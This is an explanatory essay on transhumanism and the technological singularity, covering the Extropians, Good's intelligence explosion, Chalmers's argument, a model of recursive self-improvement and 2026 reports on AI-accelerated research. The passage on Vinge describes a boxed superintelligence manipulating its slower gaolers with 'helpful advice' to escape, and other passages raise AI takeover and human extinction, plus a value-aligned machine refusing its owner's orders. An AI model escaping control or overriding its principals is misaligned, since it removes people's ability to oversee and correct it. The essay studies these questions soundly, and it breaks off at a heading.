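# Transhumanism and the technological singularity: should accelerating AI be welcomed or restrained?

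## What are transhumanism and the technological singularity?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of human life, ability and mood. Transhumanists want medicine that stops ageing and drugs or devices that improve thinking, and many hope people will eventually have bodies and minds quite unlike today's. The technological singularity is a future period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes too fast or too deeply for people today to predict. Someone can believe in one without the other. A transhumanist may expect only slow medical progress, and a person who doesn't want enhancement may still expect machines to overtake humanity. But the two ideas have been closely linked since the 1990s, because building a machine much more intelligent than any scientist seems the quickest way to achieve transhumanists'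 other goals.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Much of the disagreement among transhumanists is about how hard alignment is.

### What transhumanists believe

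The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 as the title of a short chapter. He meant "man remaining man, but transcending himself", a phrase Max More quotes in the opening chapter of More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). Huxley never built a philosophy on the idea. More, a British-born philosopher who later ran a cryonics company, coined the term again in 1990 without knowing of Huxley's use. His transhumanists want to use science and technology to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form". Unlike Huxley, he allows that people might stop being human and become what he calls "posthuman".

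Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined "posthuman" more precisely, as a being with at least one general capacity (length of healthy life, cognition or emotion) that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain. Someone of ordinary intelligence who stayed healthy for five hundred years would qualify. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for people alive today. The *Transhumanist FAQ* of 2003, of which he was the main author, adds the political demand that the technologies be widely available.

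Transhumanists define their view in various ways, but they agree on a good deal. They regard ageing and death as problems to solve, and human nature as one point on an evolutionary path that deserves no special loyalty. Most are also functionalists about the mind, which means they think that a belief or a pain is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, a mind must run on something physical, but not necessarily a brain. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with synthetic parts that did the same job, functionalists think the same person might come out at the end. Transhumanists also typically grant moral status on the basis of qualities such as sentience and sapience, regardless of species. Together with functionalism, this implies that a machine could in principle be a person, with a person's moral claims. Anyone who doubts functionalism will find a large part of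 the transhumanist programme much less attractive, especially uploading (the transfer of a mind to a computer).

More also writes that transhumanists want continual improvement and believe progress is possible and desirable. He rejects two claims critics often make, that transhumanists seek a final state of perfection and that they think progress is inevitable.

Transhumanists disagree about politics, ethics, how fast technology will advance and how dangerous it is. By More's account, many transhumanists of the late 1980s and 1990s, perhaps most, were broadly libertarian, while a later wing of liberal democrats took the name "technoprogressive". Their ethics range from virtue theory to the utilitarianism of David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering by redesigning the nervous system. More wrote in 2013 that even the most worried transhumanists supported strong though cautious advance and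 thought that attempts to block it would only add to the risk. That is no longer true, because some people who came out of his own organisation now reject that position.

### The Extropians

In 1988 More and Tom W. Bell published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine whose title Bell had coined as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996) defines extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other qualities, and extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase it. Extropianism was a libertarian-leaning form of transhumanism. The reading list in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* includes both Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, about machines that would build things atom by atom, and Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan 1995), a cover story for the *Observer*, described the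 Extropians to British readers as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted immortality and the privatisation of the oceans.

The Extropy Institute, which More and his friends ran, opened an email list in 1991 and held conferences from 1994. Its magazine had only several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*, a critical account of the group by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The email list mattered more. Its prominent members included Bostrom, Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a very young self-taught theorist of AI, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *a double feature on the extropians*. More has since claimed, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, that most of current transhumanism grew from the Extropians, which is plausible, though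 he is not a neutral source. Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Under its later name, Humanity+, it became the movement's central body after the Extropy Institute closed.

Yudkowsky argued on the list for building superintelligence but later completely reversed his position. On 9 January 2026 he debated the matter online with More, the researcher Anders Sandberg and the designer Natasha Vita-More. The organisers' announcement, *AI and Human Change*, described the four as longtime friends, with Yudkowsky supporting a global halt and More supporting progress through informed risk-taking. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report whose author describes himself as firmly pro-AI, likens the evening to a revival of the late-1990s arguments by the same people. Vita-More said that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and that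 they were "not aligned".

### How the singularity got its name

The mathematician John von Neumann was apparently the first to apply the word "singularity" to human history. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/*x* does at zero. In the 1958 memorial essay *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. (More's chapter dates the conversation itself to 1958, but von Neumann died in February 1957.) As far as Ulam's report shows, von Neumann had technology in general in mind and did not mention thinking machines.

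I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of humanity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the widely quoted version of his argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them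 how to keep it under control.

Good assumes, without arguing for it in the passage, that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. If the difficulty of design rises faster than the designer's ability, the loop slows down. He also mentions only in passing that the machine must be docile; ensuring this is now called the alignment problem. Neither point made him hesitate. His paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

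Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's argument, first in a 1983 magazine column and then at length in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called a human-level mind running a million times faster only weakly superhuman, whereas strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. To illustrate, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight.

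The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He reasons from long exponential trends, especially in computing power, and expects people to merge with their machines and the singularity to arrive in 2045.

### One word, three claims

By the late 1990s, people already disagreed about what "singularity" meant. In an exchange on the Extropians mailing list, Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The term covers at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

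Von Neumann seems to have meant accelerating change, a claim about trends that is also central to Kurzweil's case. But the trend people usually cite is exponential growth, which contains no singularity. If a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its size, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, it doubles at regular intervals. The past looks flat and the future steep from every date on the curve, so no date is special. A singularity requires the proportional growth rate itself to rise with *x*. If d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², for instance, *x* becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(*kx*₀), where *x*₀ is the starting value. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so even this equation is only a reason to think that something will interrupt the trend. Steady exponential growth is not enough to predict a singularity, and a forecaster who names a year must add some further event, such as computers matching the human brain.

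Vinge himself emphasized the prediction horizon. He noticed that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than themselves. In 1993 he described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded". Five years later, on the list, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, which is easier to defend. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, considered the common comparison of people facing posthumans with insects facing people. He pointed out that insects cope rather well. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people without understanding human life. So people might predict some of what a superior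 intelligence would do, at the level of detail that concerns them, without following its thoughts. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing can be known about the world after a singularity, but it gives little reassurance about how people would fare in it.

Good's claim of an intelligence explosion is that AI systems would design better AI systems, with each round making the next faster or larger. This could happen without a long prior acceleration, and technology could keep accelerating for other reasons without it. Hanson made a similar point against Vinge. He reckoned that if total computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its rate of the time, the economy would double about every two years. That would be astonishing by historical standards, but perhaps still not the runaway Vinge had described. After reading Vinge's replies, Hanson stopped trying to hold the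 discussion to one concept and concluded that Vinge just meant that big changes will come "when we get superhumans".

### Why Vinge was afraid

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that if the singularity was possible at all, it would happen, and he rejected each way he considered of preventing or containing it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first", even if every government fears the outcome. He thought confining the machine would fail too, and compared it to a prisoner whose gaolers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also rejected building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able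 than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

He thought the physical extinction of humanity was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals, and suggested that a posthuman world might keep human-level minds as components in larger systems. He wrote that even the largest avalanche begins with something small, and that people could still choose the starting conditions and might make the result less hostile. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building machines from scratch, but by the end of the essay he was unsure, since enhanced humans would carry a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

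His argument against bans rests on incentives. He did not examine treaties or ask what governments might do if they all shared his fear and could check on one another.

### Welcome or restrain?

Present-day answers fall roughly into four groups, though individuals move between them.

Some people would welcome superintelligence and hasten it. Good took this view in his sentence about survival, as does effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun in 2022 that wants technology to advance as fast as possible with little regulation. In the January debate, More, who is close to this group, stressed the danger of going without AGI, arguing that ageing will otherwise kill everyone now alive. He accepts, however, that people should weigh the risks as they go.

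Others welcome the goal but want to guide how it is reached. They rely on layers of imperfect safeguards, which participants in the debate called the "Swiss cheese" model, and on defences such as vaccines that would make a dangerous world easier to survive. The Human+ AI Project, which convened the debate, recommends alignment that is adaptive and cooperative, and Mindplex takes alignment to mean that humans and machines share core values and each adjust to the other. This differs from making a system do what its users intend, because a machine that shared its owner's values might still refuse her orders.

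Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development until it is safe. He thinks nobody understands the inner workings of current AI well enough to control a superintelligence built the same way, and that such a machine would kill everyone. He therefore thinks governments should ban it by treaty and enforce the ban with bombs if necessary. He disagrees with the steerers about whether partial safeguards are any use against a machine smarter than the safeguards' designers.

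The last group rejects the goal. Bioconservatives oppose technologies that would alter human nature, on secular or religious grounds, and would still oppose them if they were guaranteed to be safe. IAI's *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature* states this complaint in its title, but also quotes a defender who accepts the old charge that transhumanism is "the world's most dangerous idea" and replies that plenty of dangerous ideas have been good for humanity. Some critics reject the goal for political reasons. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), reviewed by Ćirković (2026) in *The penalty of Adams*, treats the whole enterprise as Silicon Valley's crusade "to Control the Fate of Humanity".

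Doubting that a singularity will happen is different from opposing it. Hanson questioned the speed of the change without asking anyone to prevent it. A bioconservative may think superintelligence is a fantasy and still object to people wanting it. Someone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at a few per cent may still want strict controls because of the stakes. Vinge feared the singularity but also doubted it would happen. When he ranked his scenarios for the Extropians in September 1998, he put a very sudden takeoff first and no singularity at all second, reasoning that programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their own software.

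## Is a singularity likely, and would it be sudden?

Vinge knew that his 1998 ranking was a guess and called betting on the matter "really foolish". Others have tried to do better. Kurzweil argues from long trends in technology, the philosopher David Chalmers from a short chain of premises, and a group of economists from a model of how research builds on its own results. All of their arguments depend on how much faster AI will improve once AI does the improving, and until 2026 people outside the AI companies had almost no data on that.

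### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil published his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay and built *The Singularity Is Near* on it. He thinks biological and technological evolution speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, then used those computers to design better ones. Progress in any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, slowing as it nears its limits, but Kurzweil argues that a new technology has always taken over. He traces computing through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and finds that the computation a dollar could buy grew exponentially through all five. Because he thinks the growth rate is also slowly rising, he expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

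Kurzweil has repeated the same two dates for many years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his own forecasts at 86 per cent, though some independent estimates are much lower. Some critics call the forecast disguised religion, but that wouldn't show that the trends behind it are false.

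The weaker step is from cheap computation to intelligence. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but gave it better than even odds before 2100. Hardware and software have both improved quickly since then. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have increased the computing power used to train leading models four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It also reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Kurzweil's 2029 date looks less far-fetched than it did in 2010. His 2045 date also depends on how machines change the trend once they contribute to the research.

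### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers put Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into numbered premises so that opponents could see which one they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
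2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers sets loose time limits, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualifies each line of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. A successful government ban on superintelligence would therefore not refute his argument.

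Chalmers bases his claim that there will be AI on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose held that no computer program could reproduce human thinking. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require a conventional computer, and that if brains depend on exotic quantum processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block held that a perfect simulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Someone who thinks the mind isn't mechanical can still reject the premise.

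The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers requires an "extendible method", which Muehlhauser (2012) explains as one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily adjust the process to produce greater intelligence. Brain emulation may have the same defect, because a faithful copy of a brain nobody understands could be about as hard to improve as the brain itself. So the best argument for Chalmers's starting premise does little to support the next one. Machine learning meets the requirement much better, since developers can add computing power and data, or find a better training algorithm.

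The last step, from AI+ to AI++, needs improvements that don't shrink too fast. Suppose one machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, which designs one 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is more intelligent than the last, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Chalmers rules this out with a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Most of the later dispute is about whether that thesis is true.

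Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without getting more intelligent. Suppose designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and the designers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the intervals add up to four years. Chalmers says physics would stop the process before it reached infinite speed, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

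### A model of the feedback loop

One equation captures much of the disagreement. Let *I* be the intelligence of the best AI systems, and suppose those systems do the research that improves them. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*k*

where *c* sets the initial pace and *k* stands for the returns to research effort. When *I* doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2^*k*. The value of *k* combines two opposing effects: better AI makes for better researchers, but the remaining discoveries may be harder to make. Yudkowsky had the same quantity in view when he identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

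With *I* = 1 at the start and *c* = 1 per year, three values of *k* give very different histories.

| Time | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

When *k* is below 1, intelligence keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. When *k* is 1, growth is exponential, and the forum post *Why AI may not foom* interprets Chalmers's proportionality thesis this way. When *k* is above 1, intelligence in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. The speed explosion has *k* = 2, because speed grows by a fixed percentage per year of the machine's own time, and a faster machine fits proportionally more of those years into each calendar year.

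A real process can't follow the curve in the last column all the way, because chips and energy are finite and some experiments can't be sped up. When one of these becomes the limiting input, extra intelligence produces less progress and *k* falls. Growth could still be faster than exponential before then, although a post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, treats the impossibility of infinite growth as ruling this out. In the table, intelligence has grown 400-fold by the time the equation has five weeks left to run, and a limit that stopped it there would come too late to matter to most people.

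A high *k* also doesn't guarantee that an explosion happens soon. With *k* = 1.5 and *c* at one-hundredth of its value in the table, the runaway takes two hundred years. Whether an explosion happens is a separate question from whether it is sudden, and people who agree about *k* can disagree about the date.

### More's surge and Hanson's doubts

Max More accepts most of the transhumanist future but rejects the idea that progress will become vertical. In the published dialogue *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he distinguishes an instantaneous break with all the rules of the past, a runaway of AI that leaves humans behind, and a "surge" into a transhuman and posthuman era. He favours the surge. About ten years later, 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quoted him making the same complaint about curves that look exponential "until they become vertical".

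More returned to the subject in two 2025 essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. He expects economic, social, organisational and psychological factors to act as brakes. A superintelligent chemist, to take an example that isn't his, would still need a factory, a supply of reagents, volunteers for trials, and managers willing to replace a process that already makes money. More also questions whether human-level AI would turn into superintelligence automatically and at once. If he is right about that, Chalmers's "soon after" could be a long time. Even if he is wrong, the brakes could still work, because they limit how quickly a machine's ideas can be put into practice.

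Hanson had made a related argument on the Extropians' list in 1998. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and pointed out two facts that conflict with this. Progress accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and in the twentieth century processors became vastly faster without much change in the rate of economic growth. Finney replied that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold. Hanson agreed that they would make a difference, but he saw no reason to expect the very rapid growth Vinge described unless processor speed and growth were fairly directly related.

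They also disagreed about what happens when ideas arrive faster than society can absorb them. Finney imagined a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead and others hanging back. Hanson answered that economies had long had more ideas than anyone could implement. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, went further and argued that the singularity had already happened. In his view, a kind of superhuman intelligence had existed for years, because markets and large firms produce things no single mind understands, such as a Boeing 747.

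Hanson's later essay *Fund UberTool?* describes how a set of tools can enter a "storm" of mutual improvement when each helps to make the next better. Such storms usually end quickly, and he counted at most three in human history with a large effect on the world's growth. This is good evidence about ordinary tools, but it is weaker as a forecast for AI because people did the thinking in every earlier storm, whereas an AI system capable of research would improve the thinking as well.

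### The complexity brake and diminishing returns

In a 2011 reply to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that human-level AI would first require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They said this understanding gets harder to extend as it grows, because each layer of the brain that researchers explain reveals more exceptions and demands more specialised theories. They called this the "complexity brake" and argued that faster computers would not remove it, because computing power does not by itself provide scientific understanding.

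Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks. The genome that specifies it contains only tens of millions of bytes, excluding repetition, so the brain must build much of its structure by repeating simpler patterns. This limits the length of the genome's instructions, but short instructions can still be very hard to understand. AI developers mostly avoided the problem by training large networks on human text, which produced systems that write and program well without anyone first explaining how people do either. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that such an explanation had to come first, at least for those abilities.

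The Interconnects newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development but predicts that friction will disrupt the loop of self-improvement. Adding more agents to a problem brings more repetition and lost work, so the writer expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. He still expects momentous social changes within a few years.

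In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity by drawing on the finding by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. If AI research behaves the same way, each gain in intelligence will be harder to achieve than the last, and *k* may well be below 1. Thorstad also cites bottlenecks and physical limits, and concludes that people who predict an explosion need much stronger arguments than they have given.

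Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, take diminishing returns seriously but conclude that feedback could overcome them. The chip industry had to hire its extra researchers, whereas an AI company that has automated its research can run more copies of them, and improved software makes each copy better or cheaper to run. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress per year can accelerate even when further improvements require more work. Writing, printing and digital networks sped up progress by letting more people work in parallel and sparing them from repeating one another's efforts. The Bloom evidence therefore shows that diminishing returns exist, which almost everyone accepts, but doesn't settle whether they would outweigh the growth of a research workforce that expands through its own discoveries.

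In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate advances in AI methods from useful applications and from adoption. They argue that adoption moves at the speed of institutions, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology too, so the term allows for large effects. Their view resembles More's brakes, though they have no interest in an eventual posthuman era. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would reply that a superintelligence might persuade or bypass slow institutions, but this reply assumes that laboratory research will produce a superintelligence.

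### The loop in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its progress towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that designs and develops its successor with no human help. *When AI builds itself* states that the company has not reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control, and that AGI would need new ideas.

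Anthropic then reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, meaning that it carried out those tasks from end to end under supervision (Mint, *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*). The share passes 90 per cent if it includes tasks on which Claude collaborates with people. These figures are self-reported, and they measure the share of tasks rather than the speed of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster.

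To find out whether the loop could sustain itself, Cunningham and his eight co-authors split it into three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort yields better algorithms. For each link, they ask by what percentage the output changes when the input changes by 1 per cent. If the three numbers multiply to more than 1, which is the same condition as *k* above 1, progress speeds up even when the company hires nobody and buys no chips.

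Two of the numbers can be roughly estimated. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is near 1. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, on a scale tied to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The loop must have a strength of at least 1, so the remaining link must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra point on the index has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with a recent model, and the index had risen 16 points since Claude's coding tool appeared in February 2025, which works out to about 9 per cent a point. On those figures, the loop's strength is roughly 0.6, below the required 1.

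Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its errors run in both directions. They think the fourfold claim is very likely too high, and it covers only engineers' tasks, which are one part of research. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. The model also allows for "growth spurts". If a training process has two necessary parts and AI speeds up only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, and a chip routine that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double in speed. In a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, two of the group listed several such reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they found none of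 them overwhelming and could not rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually optimistic about technology, was more confident. He wrote in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he still expected AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he allowed that he might be underestimating it, as many forecasters had before him.

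A feedback loop too weak to run away may still speed up progress considerably. If each gain in capability leads to a further gain half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or 2, so progress settles at twice its former pace. In general, a loop of strength *f* multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *f*), as long as *f* is below 1 and the outside inputs keep growing as before. Naam's estimate seems to imply a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would add 11 to 25 per cent to the pace.

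### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the first detailed outside check. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

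Anthropic had earlier reported lower speed-ups, of at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. He also notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

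If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has raised the pace about 1.7 times, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.4 in the simple formula. That is well above what Naam's estimate appears to allow, unless he measures strength differently. It is also well below 1, so his main conclusion, that nobody has yet shown a runaway, still holds. Marcus's description of the results as faster coding is harder to defend, because METR measured how quickly the models improved overall on benchmarks. But he was right that humans are still in charge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR as finding that humans control the process and mostly use the models as assistants, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

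METR gave several reasons for caution. The benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on "messy" work may be slower, as the reporters Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better than it is. METR gave very little weight to polls in which staff claimed to be 12 times as productive, because the answers took no effort and faster employees don't speed up a company proportionately. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

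The redactions matter most for the forecast. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the review and had no confidence in the conclusion. Zvi reads the report as showing that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) listed a TechCrunch headline in which Anthropic warned that it was very close. Informed people can differ this much because small changes in the loop's strength have larger effects as the loop gets stronger. Raising its strength from 0.4 to 0.5 takes the pace from about 1.7 times to 2, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes the pace from 5 times to 10. A modest error about the loop's current strength, or about how fast it is strengthening,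 can therefore change the forecast from a few years of good progress to an explosion.

Diminishing returns therefore remain a plausible objection, although Thorstad's version needs updating because AI now does part of the research. The objection about adoption has held up better in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also distinguish "narrow" abilities, useful for improving algorithms, from the "broad" ones on which most of the economy depends, and show that the narrow kind could accelerate on its own. Local opposition also slows data-centre construction, and American developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. More's idea of a surge seems a reasonable description of the world outside the laboratories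 so far, though a survey of the last three years is little guide to what firms would do with much better systems.

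## Is it good to change human beings radically?

More's surge and Good's explosion would both give people far more power over their bodies and minds than anyone has now. If the technology works and nothing goes badly wrong on the way, should people want to use it to become posthuman? Transhumanists argue that ageing is a harm worth ending, that some of the best possible lives may lie outside the human range, and that people are entitled to alter themselves. These arguments have different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

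### Is ageing a harm like any other?

In Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a dragon demands thousands of people to eat every day. No weapon can hurt it, so the kingdom gets used to it. Officials build a railway to deliver the victims on time, and wise men teach that the dragon has its place in the natural order. When engineers work out how to pierce its scales, respected people object that life without the dragon would lose its meaning. In the end a missile kills it, and the king grieves for everyone who died because his people hadn't started sooner. The dragon is ageing, and the argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

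1. Dying is bad for people when it deprives them of further years worth living.
2. Ageing kills many people who would have had such years if they had stayed healthy.
3. A harm is no smaller for being natural, universal or familiar.
4. So people have good reason to prevent ageing if they can do it at an acceptable cost.

Bostrom wants more years of health, and doesn't count extra years on a ventilator as success. He estimated that curing all heart disease and cancer would add only six or seven years to life expectancy, presumably because old people would soon die of something else. This is why transhumanists want to treat ageing itself.

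Some critics deny that the extra years would be worth having. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become intolerable. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept a woman of 342 at the age of 42. If her character stayed the same, Williams thought, she would eventually run out of things that could matter to her. If it changed enough to keep her interested, she would have little reason to regard the later person's life as her own. But this argument doesn't count against living to 150, and a person who could stop taking the elixir would not be trapped in an endless life.

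Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, objected to more modest extensions of life too. He doubted that a professional tennis player would get much from playing 25 per cent more tennis, and thought that people take life seriously because they have so little time. But a fifty-year-old in a rich country can expect to live roughly ten years longer than one could in 1900, and it would be hard to show that people take life less seriously as a result.

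The fable's weakness is that killing a dragon has no side effects. If people stopped dying of old age, either the population would grow or people would have to have fewer children, and judges, professors and dictators could hold their posts for centuries. Term limits would solve this problem for judges, but they have often failed to remove dictators. These effects don't make ageing good, but they should be weighed in deciding what harms are acceptable in ending it.

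### Lives outside the human range

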